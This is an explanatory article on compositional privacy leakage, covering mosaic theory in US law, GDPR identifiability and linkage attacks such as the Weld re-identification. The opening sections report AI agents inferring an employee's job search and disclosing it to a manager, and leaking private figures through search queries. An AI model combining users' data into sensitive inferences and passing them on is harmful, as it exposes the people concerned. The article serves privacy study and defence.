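# Privacy breaches from combining AI outputs that are harmless alone

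## What it means for harmless outputs to reveal a secret together

Compositional leakage is a privacy failure in which someone can infer a sensitive fact by combining several AI outputs, none of which reveals it alone. It is the AI form of the mosaic effect, a term from American national-security law for the same problem with information of any kind. The outputs can be answers to a user's questions, published statistics, search queries a program sends, or messages between programs.

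*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional employee who asks an AI assistant to put together the week's expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge in a bank statement, the matching lunch in a calendar, an address book entry identifying one Jason M. as a recruiter at a competitor, and a search by the employee for "non-compete validity" (whether a clause that bars someone from joining a rival firm would hold up). Together these suggest that the employee is looking for a job with the competitor. The assistant writes this into the report, which goes to the employee's manager. Nobody had broken into a tool, given the assistant a hidden instruction or corrupted its data. The team tested six models on 1,000 constructed tasks with the same structure, and the models revealed the sensitive conclusion 88.6% of the time on average.

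The assistant in this story is an agent. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes an agent as a language model running in a loop, in which it reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. Many of these actions are tool calls. The model writes a request to an outside program, such as a database or a search engine, and the program's result is added to the text that the model reads before its next step. In the expense case, the model could connect the four results because they were all in that text.

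Qiao and colleagues turn the example into a definition. The conclusion must be sensitive, such as an illness, a debt or a plan to quit. No single tool result can support it, even for a reader who knows what the user asked for, but two or more results together must.

Qiao and colleagues use "support" to mean support with high confidence, as judged by a language model and subject to an audit. They say this is a measurement, not a relation of strict logic. An output can therefore raise some suspicion and still count as non-revealing, as long as it stays below the high-confidence threshold. So the definition covers both cases where each output carries a little evidence for the secret and cases where each carries none.

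### Accumulation

Suppose that about one employee in a thousand at a firm is secretly negotiating with a competitor. Before seeing any outputs, an onlooker puts the odds for any given employee at about 1 to 1,000. Then an output appears that is twenty times as likely if the employee is negotiating as if not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that factor, called the likelihood ratio. Two more independent outputs of the same strength each multiply the odds by another twenty.

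| Outputs seen | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 20 to 1,000 | 2% |
| Two | 400 to 1,000 | 29% |
| Three | 8,000 to 1,000 | 89% |

These outputs reveal the secret by accumulation, meaning that weak evidence adds up. All three are equally informative, and the table would be the same in any order. On a logarithmic scale, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, each output adds about 4.3 bits. The onlooker starts about 10 bits short of even odds, so the third output takes them from doubt to near-certainty only because the first two have already closed most of the gap.

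Weaker evidence has the same effect, but it takes more outputs. An output that only doubles the odds raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2%, which hardly any reviewer would worry about. Ten such outputs multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the onlooker's probability to about 50%.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the outputs are independent given whether the secret is true. In the expense case, the restaurant charge and the calendar entry are not independent because both record the same lunch. Someone who has seen one learns little from the other, so counting both as separate factors would overstate the evidence. Dependence can also have the opposite effect, making two outputs stronger evidence together than the product of their separate factors would suggest.

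### Joint-only disclosure

The extreme case of that is easy to build. The secret is a single bit, 1 if the employee is leaving and 0 if not. The first share is a random bit, chosen by a fair coin toss. The second share is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the random bit and the secret, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

If the secret is 0, the two shares are equally likely to be 0 and 0 or 1 and 1. If the secret is 1, they are equally likely to be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. A person who holds only the second share and sees a 1 therefore learns nothing about the secret, because a 1 is just as likely under either secret. The likelihood ratio is one, so the odds don't change. A person who holds both shares can XOR them to recover the secret with certainty.

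*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats XOR as the canonical example of information that exists only in combination. Each input alone carries 0 bits about the result, but the two together carry the full 1 bit. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) has a version with two coins. Learning how one coin landed does not change the odds that the two match, but learning how both landed shows whether they match.

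Cryptographers make such shares on purpose, so that no one custodian of a key can read it. Someone who holds nine of ten shares still learns nothing about the key. Cutting a secret into pieces does not have that property. If someone cuts an eight-letter password into four pairs of letters, a person with one pair has only about 309 million possibilities left to try instead of 209 billion, and each further pair reduces the number again.

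Ordinary outputs rarely split a secret so cleanly, since nobody designed them to, but some come close. In one test case from Qiao and colleagues, a tool result shows that a coded marker occurs in a certain record but does not identify the person. Another result links that record to a person and explains what the marker would mean, but does not show whether the marker is present. The judge found that neither result supported the conclusion alone, but the two together did. The split is still imperfect because the first result includes a hint about the type of marker.

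The expense report involves both mechanisms. A recruiter's contact card and a lunch with somebody called Jason M. are not evidence of job-hunting separately, but they are together because they share a name. The search about non-compete clauses raises some suspicion by itself and adds to the other evidence.

Telling the mechanisms apart matters for defence. A cap on how far any one output may shift the odds at least slows accumulation, because an attacker then needs more outputs. The same cap is useless against joint-only disclosure, because each share by itself does not shift the odds at all and so passes even the strictest cap.

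### Why "harmless" does not describe an output by itself

Whether an output is harmless depends on several things outside it, and the examples above already contain them.

Whether a leak counts as compositional depends partly on how probable a secret must become before a reviewer considers it revealed. If the threshold is 50%, the three outputs in the table leak the secret only as a full set. If it is 25%, two of the same outputs are enough. If it is 1%, each output leaks the secret alone, so the case is no longer compositional, because a compositional leak requires that no single output support the conclusion.

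Another is auxiliary information, meaning whatever the person combining the outputs already knows or can find elsewhere. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, name the web, public records and knowledge of the subject area as typical sources. In the odds example, auxiliary information sets the starting odds. A manager who already puts the chance at one in ten needs only one of the three outputs to get to 69%. With the XOR shares, a person who already has the random bit needs only the second share to recover the secret. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, formally model the secret as a function of the attacker's state, which contains both the answers collected so far and whatever the attacker knew at the start.

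Whether an output is harmless also depends on what else is already public. Ganta and colleagues imagine two hospitals in one city that each publish discharge records without names. Both follow a rule called k-anonymity, which makes every record share its age band, zip code area and similar details with at least k − 1 others. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. Four records from one hospital fit her, one with AIDS, one with heart disease and two with a viral infection. Six records from the other fit her, and their diagnoses include AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer. Only AIDS appears at both hospitals, so if Alice visited them for the same complaint, her employer can infer that she has AIDS.

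Neither hospital could have found this problem by studying its own table. The first release may have been safe until the other hospital published. Statistical agencies face this difficulty in practice. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) describes a situation in which an agency has to scrap a planned release because it interacts with earlier ones, although each release had passed as low-risk when assessed by itself. That agency at least knows about its own earlier releases and can still hold back the new one.

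### Leaks that need only one output

Most research on AI and privacy has been about other problems. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either training data leakage or direct exposure of users' chats.

In direct disclosure, the output itself contains the sensitive fact and reaches someone who should not have it. A filter that reads the output might catch this. A wide search can still end in a direct disclosure. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's research tool finding the name of a person's cat, a detail of the sort websites use for password recovery, in a comment in the code of a web page. Finding it took some work, but the whole fact was on a single page, so the tool didn't have to combine anything.

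Memorisation, unlike compositional leakage, always concerns a model's training data. Loosely, a model has memorised a passage from that data when it gives the passage an unusually high probability, and a user extracts the passage by prompting the model to reproduce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point out that reproducing a training passage does not prove memorisation, since a capable model can also guess predictable text. They compare each result with similar passages that the model never saw. On Wikipedia entries, the open model OLMo 2 32B completed ten-token endings (a token is a word or part of one) from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. In compositional leakage, the secret need not come from the training data. The conclusion about the job-hunting employee need not have been in any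 training set or file. An agent reached it by reading four results together, and deleting records from the training data would not have prevented it.

Composition is harder to distinguish from inference based on a single text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 reviews. Lahjouji and Colaco classify a deduction from one response as inference and a disclosure that takes two or more responses as composition, which would make the peer-review case inference. They classify combined statistics from a single database separately, as aggregation, though the logic is the same as for composition.

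Whether an output reveals a secret alone or only in combination with others depends on the reader's abilities. The accuracy that Desai and colleagues measured depends heavily on how much of a person's writing the model has probably seen in training. A related model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, but of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unknown. The model can combine a single text with auxiliary information it already has. If a reviewer has published a lot of prose, an anonymous review that once could identify them only alongside signed samples can now identify them by itself.

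### Who does the combining

Patil and colleagues study an outside attacker who questions several agents, each holding a different table. Each agent truthfully gives a fragment that it treats as harmless. For example, one matches customer numbers to names, and another matches customer numbers to purchases. The attacker then joins the answers to link names to purchases. In the basic version of this set-up, no agent sees what the others have revealed.

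*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who asks no questions and only watches the web searches an agent sends out of a company, as a search provider or logging service might. The observer sees the queries in order, but not the company's documents, the agent's reasoning or its final answer. In the paper's example, two queries concern the growth in online traffic at a retailer called Lee's Market in 2020. The next query turns to a new question and contains the figure 15%. The agent had found the growth figure in a private file and carried it into this search, so an observer who connects it to the earlier queries can conclude that traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15%. This is close to joint-only disclosure, because neither the queries about growth nor the figure reveals the growth rate alone.

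An internet provider may learn a good deal from even less than that. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, used only the network addresses that research agents visited and the times of the visits. They recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by their own measure of similarity. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 domains per task, with distinctive timing, which helps the eavesdropper.

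In the expense report, there is no attacker. The agent combines the information itself and gives the manager the conclusion. Because the secret appears in writing inside the system before anyone outside has it, a check on the final answer could detect it. A questioner or an eavesdropper instead draws the conclusion privately, after the system has released the last harmless-looking output.

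## The mosaic argument: when a collection deserves protection that its parts do not

If a secret comes out only when someone combines harmless pieces of information, it is not obvious whom the law should stop, or what it should stop them from doing. American lawyers have argued about this since the 1970s, first over state secrets and later over police surveillance. Their reasoning, known as the mosaic theory, can be summarized as three premises and a conclusion.

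1. Each item is harmless by itself.
2. Someone is able and willing to gather the items and combine them.
3. The whole would do harm.
4. So the holder may withhold the items, or the law may restrict their collection.

The mosaic argument is needed only when each item is harmless alone, because ordinary secrecy and privacy rules already cover items that do harm alone. As the hospital example showed, whether an item is harmless depends on who reads it.

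Whether someone can and will combine the items is a question of fact. That person must want the whole, be able to get the other pieces and see how they fit. The item in dispute must also make a difference, because withholding it protects nothing if a rival can learn the same thing from a newspaper. The effort required matters too. Court files scattered over a hundred towns were safe from a nosy neighbour who had to search them by hand, but they are much less safe now that language models have made that kind of searching easy.

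Anyone deciding whether to protect a collection has to weigh the harm it could do against the usefulness of its items. A collection of government contracts might help a foreign spy, but it might also expose a corrupt minister. Most people who ask for a single contract want it for the information it contains, not to combine it with others.

Even if all three premises hold, they do not justify withholding every item. Withholding either of the two XOR shares protects the secret completely, so there is no reason to withhold both. Where evidence accumulates, withholding a few outputs may keep the reader's odds low enough. The premises therefore support withholding only some of the items, and somebody has to choose which. They are also compatible with leaving the items unrestricted and restricting the person who combines them. If the person making the argument never identifies the other pieces,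 the same argument could be used to withhold almost any fact, because almost any fact could be part of some harmful whole.

### Governments keeping secrets

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued American intelligence officials, alleging that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages abroad. The government refused to confirm or deny the interceptions. One answer would reveal little, but a list of who had and had not been overheard could help a foreign service work out which channels the agency was monitoring. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this reasoning and compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" out of thousands of innocuous pieces. Without the answers, the plaintiffs could not prove that the agency had intercepted their messages.

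The Supreme Court took up the idea in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two requesters had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, to ask who had carried out research for MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and also the names of their institutions, because an observer who knew the university might be able to work out the researcher. The Court reasoned that the CIA's director should decide whether a trivial-looking detail mattered because the director, unlike a judge, could see the whole picture.

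President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) put a narrower version of the argument into the rules on classified documents. It let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation revealed an additional association or relationship that met the standard for classification and that the individual items did not already reveal. This is very close to the definition of compositional leakage that Qiao and colleagues use for AI agents. The rule covers a compilation that already exists, whereas in *Halkin* and *Sims* the government worried that an adversary might complete a mosaic with pieces from elsewhere.

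David Pozen, a legal scholar, attacked that more speculative use in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). Pozen accepted that intelligence services learn secrets by combining scraps, but objected that a vague mosaic claim is unfalsifiable. An agency need not name the other pieces, who holds them or what conclusion they would support, and it can say that naming them would give the secret away, so a judge has nothing to test. Pozen found only one court that had rejected a mosaic argument in a Freedom of Information case in more than thirty years.

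The government applied the mosaic argument broadly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when civil liberties groups asked the Justice Department for the names of the people it was detaining. The department replied that a full list would let terrorist groups follow the investigation, and the appeals court in Washington agreed in 2003. Detainees were free to tell lawyers, families and the press that they were in custody, so the government's case depended on a complete list revealing more than scattered names would. The court largely took the government's word for how much more it would reveal.

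Some mosaic claims survive Pozen's objection. An agency could tell a judge, in private if necessary, which other items exist, who could get them and what they would reveal together. Privacy researchers routinely give these details when they publish an attack. Ganta and colleagues' hospital example includes both tables, the employer's prior knowledge and the employer's inference, so a sceptic can check every step. Mosaic claims that cannot be explained in this detail deserve much less deference than courts have given them.

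### Practical obscurity

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a private person in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked for the FBI's "rap sheet" on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions. Most of that is on public record in courthouses and police stations, but the Court ruled that releasing the list would invade Medico's privacy. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find after a diligent search and a computerised summary in one place.

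The Court called what Medico stood to lose "practical obscurity". Information has it when anyone may lawfully find it but hardly anyone will, because the search takes too much work. People make decisions on the assumption that nobody will go through every courthouse in the country to find out about them. One can object that this obscurity is an accident of technology rather than a right, and that if easier searching ends it, it is hard to say who took it away. But a later line of cases treats people's assumption of obscurity as something the police have to respect.

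### The same argument against the police

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police need a warrant for most searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), officials also conduct a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them follow a suspect driving on public roads. The Supreme Court found that they needed no warrant, because a driver can't reasonably expect privacy on roads where anyone can see the car.

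In the case that became *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. Passers-by could see each movement, but no one passer-by would see them all, and the appeals court held that the whole sequence revealed more than the individual movements did. The Supreme Court agreed that there had been a search, but the majority relied on the narrow ground that officers had physically attached the device to the car. Five justices went further in two concurring opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, thought that long-term tracking violates reasonable expectations of privacy even if short-term tracking does not. Justice Sotomayor was also concerned about short-term tracking, since a few trips can reveal a person's religion, politics or sex life.

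In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority built on those opinions. The police had obtained phone-company records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be.

Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, had objected to the whole approach soon after *Jones*. Kerr (2012) pointed out in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts had always judged each step of an investigation individually. If no single step is a search but the steps together are, a court must say at which step the search began, and Kerr thought judges had no good way to do so. They would also have to decide which steps belong together. Surveillance can use several methods, stop and restart, or involve more than one police force, and the theory has no rule for whether all of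 that counts as one mosaic.

Defenders of the mosaic theory replied that the law has many vague boundaries, and that the lack of a sharp line between short and long tracking does not make an hour the same as a month. In the odds table for the job-hunting employee, 0.1% and 89% are plainly different, even though no single output marks the point at which the secret comes out. Justice Alito answered in *Jones* that officers who are unsure can always get a warrant. A court can also pick a number, as the majority in *Carpenter* did with seven days. That makes the rule easy to apply, but the number is hard to justify because nothing special happens between the sixth day and the seventh.

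### Chatrie: protecting the piece because of the collection

The Supreme Court gave a different answer in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police obtained a geofence warrant, which makes a company hand over data on every phone near a crime scene. Google first supplied location records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed these to nine and received two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. They then obtained the names of three of the nine, including Okello Chatrie.

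The government argued that obtaining records of two hours of movements was not a search because they reveal little about anyone's life. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this because even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The Court had also never held that Fourth Amendment protection starts only once an intrusion "goes too far", and even an eighteen-minute wiretap is a search. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have based it on Chatrie's property right in the records.

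In a footnote, the majority asked questions much like Kerr's. If the limit were six hours, could an officer request the morning's data, skip half an hour and then request the afternoon's? If federal and state police were both investigating, would each get its own six hours? Kerr had used such questions to argue against adding up the steps of long surveillance, whereas the Court used them to argue against exempting any initial period. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the ruling surprising and "expansive". According to Dorf on Law's *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (2026), he had held that phone users give up protection for this data by voluntarily disclosing it to Google.

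Justice Alito, now in dissent, would have kept a line based on duration. He conceded that the line is hard to place precisely but thought two hours surely fell short of it. He also argued that the majority had only replaced one line-drawing problem with another. Bank records can show which church someone gives money to and whether they see a psychiatrist, yet the police can still get them without a warrant. A single company may now hold a customer's location, payments and purchases together, which makes it even harder to protect one category and leave the others unprotected.

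*Chatrie* abandons counting pieces but keeps part of the mosaic argument. The majority was concerned that officers could choose their two hours, with hindsight, from a record of everywhere the person had been. On this view, a small extract deserves protection because of the collection it comes from. This reasoning works well when one company holds the collection, but it helps less when the pieces are spread among many holders, because there is no single database for a warrant requirement to protect. Google dispersed its own collection in 2025 by moving the location records onto users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Other companies still gather location data, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives Starbucks as an example.

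Licence-plate cameras are a harder case because the individual sightings are public. The company Flock runs cameras that record passing plates in a searchable national database. In May 2026 an Oklahoma deputy looked up a car, mainly because it had a California plate, and found more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. The deputy later searched the car and found methamphetamine. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Judge Sara Hill threw out the evidence on October 1. Hill acknowledged that the cameras reveal less than phones do, but cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and objected to the police cataloguing people's whereabouts "over an extended period of time".

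In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, reached the opposite conclusion. He described the database as giving a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road, and declined to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). A judge in Norfolk, Virginia, had earlier dismissed a challenge to Flock, reasoning that fixed cameras do not capture all of a driver's movements. That case is on appeal. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees recent state and federal cases as supporting Hill's view. Flock maintains that most courts have ruled the other way.

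The two judges disagree about whether to assess the whole month, as Hill did, or the single reading, as Lewis did. *Chatrie* does not settle this, because its refusal to set a threshold concerned phones, which people carry into homes and clinics. If quantity never mattered for number plates, either looking up a single sighting would be a search or looking up a whole year of sightings would not be. A judge who wants to protect the month but not the single sighting still needs the mosaic theory, and must answer Kerr's question about where the search begins.

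### Why a true inference can wrong someone

The Fourth Amendment restrains only governments, and Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* points out that *Chatrie* does not say whether a government may buy similar data from brokers. Anyone who objects to an inference drawn by an employer, an insurer or a stranger with an AI agent needs to explain why drawing it is wrong, even when it is true and rests on facts they were free to look up.

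In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove treats aggregation, the gathering of information about a person, as a source of harm separate from disclosure. People give out facts expecting each recipient to know only a little about them. Someone who compiles those facts upsets that expectation and gains power over the person. The compiled picture can also mislead because it omits the context of each fact. One weakness of this account is that it depends on expectations. If people get used to strangers compiling everything about them, the practice no longer upsets their expectations, even though they have no more privacy than before.

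Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 article and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), depends less on what people expect. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Each social setting has norms about these, and a flow that breaks them is presumed to violate privacy unless it serves the setting's purposes better. In the expense-report case, the manager may see the lunch receipt. The conclusion that the employee is job-hunting is a different type of information, and the norms of expense claims don't entitle an assistant to pass it on.

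The theory is harder to apply when nobody sends the sensitive fact. Saying that Alice's diagnosis passed from the two hospitals to her employer implies that the hospitals sent something without either of them knowing it. It seems better to say that the violation occurred when the employer took records from a medical setting and used them to learn about a member of staff. This also explains why a doctor does nothing wrong by working out a diagnosis from scattered test results, even though the doctor combines just as much information as the employer.

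Some people reject the mosaic argument and hold that using information that is already public cannot breach privacy. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave this idea a careful form in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). On Thomson's view, people may have rights against being watched or overheard, but nobody has a right that a fact about them remain unknown. On this view, if an observer obtained every piece legitimately, combining them is just thinking, which it would be odd to forbid. American securities law treats companies' secrets similarly. Trading on important confidential information is illegal, but an analyst may combine public facts with unimportant confidential ones to reach an important conclusion. Investors regard this as skill and also call it mosaic theory.

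This view is strongest when someone merely notices a connection between things they happen to know. It is weaker when someone gathers the pieces to learn a secret, because gathering is an act, as watching is, and Thomson's own account allows objections to how a person found something out. "Already public" is also ambiguous. Alice's diagnosis followed from public tables plus what her employer knew, but nobody had published it. The prime factors of a large published number are also public in one sense, since they follow from the number by arithmetic, but banks encrypt payments on the assumption that nobody will find them.

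Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for published statistics, defines a breach differently. An inference about a person does not count as one if an observer could have drawn it just as well without that person's data.

### European law: identifiable by whom?

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when they are public, and anyone who processes them needs a lawful ground. So the argument there is more often about whether a record counts as personal data.

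The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, which explains this definition, says that deciding whether someone is identifiable must take into account all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the organisation holding the data or by another person. Relevant factors include cost, time and the available technology. The GDPR's scope therefore reflects the mosaic argument's premise that someone is able to combine the pieces. As identification gets easier, an anonymous table can become personal data even if its entries stay the same.

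The recital does not make clear whose means count when one party holds the records and another holds the key. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this question in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025 under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, which has the same definition. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for EU institutions, found that the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

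The Court held that coded data can be personal data for the Board, which has the key, but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte has no reasonable means of identifying the writers. However, the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the Board knew who they were. It therefore had to tell them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

This approach is awkward for compositional leakage because several organisations might each hold a table in which it cannot identify anyone, and each might truthfully say that it holds no personal data, even though the tables together would identify everyone in them. In a 2023 case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court partly answered this problem by reasoning that data can be personal for a company that passes them to somebody able to identify the people concerned. This reasoning could extend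 to a company that publishes a table, since publication makes the table available to anyone who could combine it with others.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, would weaken that answer. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, urged lawmakers not to adopt the change. The amendment can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, agree on it.

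The Court has been stricter about sensitive facts that someone could only infer. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A declaration could name a spouse or partner. That name is not sensitive by itself, but together with the declarant's name it can suggest the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing sensitive data, because a reader can work out the sensitive fact by comparison or deduction. In 2024 it took a similar view of online orders for pharmacy medicines, even though the customer might be buying for somebody else, so the inference need not be certain.

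In both cases, a single organisation held all the data needed for the inference. The cases do not establish that an organisation is responsible for an inference that also requires another organisation's data. They also set no threshold for how probable the inference must be, and a very low one would turn almost any shopping list into health data.

### Who is responsible when no discloser broke a rule

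The obvious party to hold responsible is the person who combines the pieces. Under the GDPR, working out a named person's illness from two lawful tables is a new use of personal data, and an employer would need a separate lawful ground for it. This puts the blame on the party that wanted the secret. But it does little about a combiner who can't be found or is outside the regulation's reach, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. In the expense-report case, the combiner is a software assistant, so responsibility falls on whoever decided what it would read and for what purpose, most likely the employer that deployed it.

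Blaming the disclosers is harder, since each can say that its own release harmed nobody. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejected this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The responsibility of the two hospitals depends largely on what each could have known. The first to publish had no other table to check against, while the second could have checked its table against the first and withheld it. The second hospital is therefore more responsible, even if its table is not the more revealing one.

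European law assigns responsibility more narrowly than Parfit does. Under the GDPR, organisations share responsibility when they jointly decide why and how to process data, and share liability for damage when they take part in the same processing. Two hospitals that publish independently do neither. Each has to assess the risk of its own release, including what outsiders could reasonably do with it. If both assessments were sound at the time, Alice may have a claim only against her employer.

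The duty could also fall on whoever can see all the pieces. A statistical agency can check a new table against its earlier ones, and a company that runs several AI agents can log what each has disclosed. When the agents belong to different owners, nobody can see all the disclosures unless the owners agree to combine their records. The combined log would itself be far more sensitive than its parts, and somebody would have to be trusted to hold it.

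## Linking records: from Weld, AOL and Netflix to language models

A linkage attack matches records about the same person in two sources. Typically one source has names and nothing private, such as an electoral roll, and the other has private facts but no names, such as a file of hospital stays. An attacker can use a few details that appear in both to attach the names to the private facts. The attacker then has a named medical record that neither publisher released.

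The details that allow the match are called quasi-identifiers. Thousands of people share a birth date or a postcode, so neither identifies anyone on its own, but a few such details together often fit only one person.

### How three details single someone out

A five-digit US ZIP code covers about 10,000 people on average. Birth dates spread over 80 years give about 29,200 possibilities, and two sexes double that to 58,400 combinations. If residents were spread evenly across these combinations, each would share a combination with about 0.17 other people in the ZIP code on average (10,000 divided by 58,400). The chance of sharing it with nobody would be about e^−0.17, or 84%.

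Each of these details matches many people on its own. About 11,000 Americans share any given birth date, and about 5,000 people in the ZIP code are of any given sex. Combining the details narrows the candidates quickly because each one divides the group left by the others. A ZIP code supplies about 15 bits of information, a birth date 14.8 and sex 1. If the details are independent, they total 30.8 bits, more than the 28.3 needed to pick one person out of 330 million.

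The result depends heavily on the size of the ZIP code.

| People in the ZIP code | Expected others with the same sex and birth date | Chance of being unique |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 30,000 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 60,000 | 1.03 | 36% |

Most people live in ZIP codes with more residents than average, so 84% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

The best-known estimate is higher still. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, calculated from the 1990 census that sex, birth date and ZIP code single out 87% of Americans (*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, 2000). Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. People still quote the 87%, but Golle's figures fit the table better. Even by his figures, most Americans have a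 unique combination. In a ZIP code of 30,000 people, about nine in ten residents share theirs with at most one other person.

### Governor Weld

Sweeney had already shown what an attacker could do with such a combination. In the 1990s the agency that bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees gave researchers the records of about 135,000 employees and their relatives. It left out names and addresses but kept each patient's sex, birth date and ZIP code. Sweeney, then a graduate student, knew that the state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge, and paid $20 for the city's voter roll. Six people on the roll had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could pick out his medical record.

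Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist, objected in *The "Re-Identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that the voter roll could not prove the match. Only about 54,000 of Cambridge's roughly 100,000 residents were on the roll, so Sweeney could not rule out an unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code. If a quarter of the 46,000 missing residents lived in Weld's ZIP code, the arithmetic above gives about an 18% chance that such a man existed. The true figure is probably lower, because many unregistered people in a university town are students, most of them much younger than Weld, who was 50.

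This gap matters less when the attacker knows that the target is in the medical file. An attacker could reasonably expect the governor to be in a file of state employees, and if only one record there fits him, it is his, even if other Cambridge residents share the same details. An attacker who uses the whole voter roll to try to name every patient doesn't know whether most people on the roll are in the file. Barth-Jones is right that in this kind of attack an incomplete roll yields only probable matches, some of them wrong.

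Barth-Jones also pointed out that Weld was an unusually easy target, because he collapsed in public in May 1996 and newspapers reported his hospital stay. This is fair, though ordinary patients also have employers and neighbours who know when they were in hospital. Since 2003, American hospitals that want to treat records as anonymous without an expert's assessment have had to cut birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to three digits at most.

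### k-anonymity and the second hospital

K-anonymity, the rule that both hospitals in Alice's case followed, also works by making details coarser. Sweeney and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati proposed it in 1998. The publisher of a table first decides which columns an outsider could know, called the quasi-identifiers. The publisher then replaces exact values in those columns with ranges, or deletes them, until every group of records that match on the quasi-identifiers has at least k members. If k is four, anyone who looks for Weld finds at least four records that fit him equally well.

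This can fail even within a single table. If all four of those patients have cancer, anyone who knows Weld is among them learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Later versions of the rule therefore required some variety of diagnoses within each group.

Variety does not help against a second table, as Ganta and colleagues' hospital example shows. These are the records at the first hospital that fit Alice, with an x for each deleted digit:

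| ZIP code | Age | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 130xx | Under 30 | AIDS |
| 130xx | Under 30 | Heart disease |
| 130xx | Under 30 | Viral infection |
| 130xx | Under 30 | Viral infection |

And these are the ones at the second:

| ZIP code | Age | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 130xx | Under 35 | AIDS |
| 130xx | Under 35 | Tuberculosis |
| 130xx | Under 35 | Flu |
| 130xx | Under 35 | Tuberculosis |
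| 130xx | Under 35 | Cancer |
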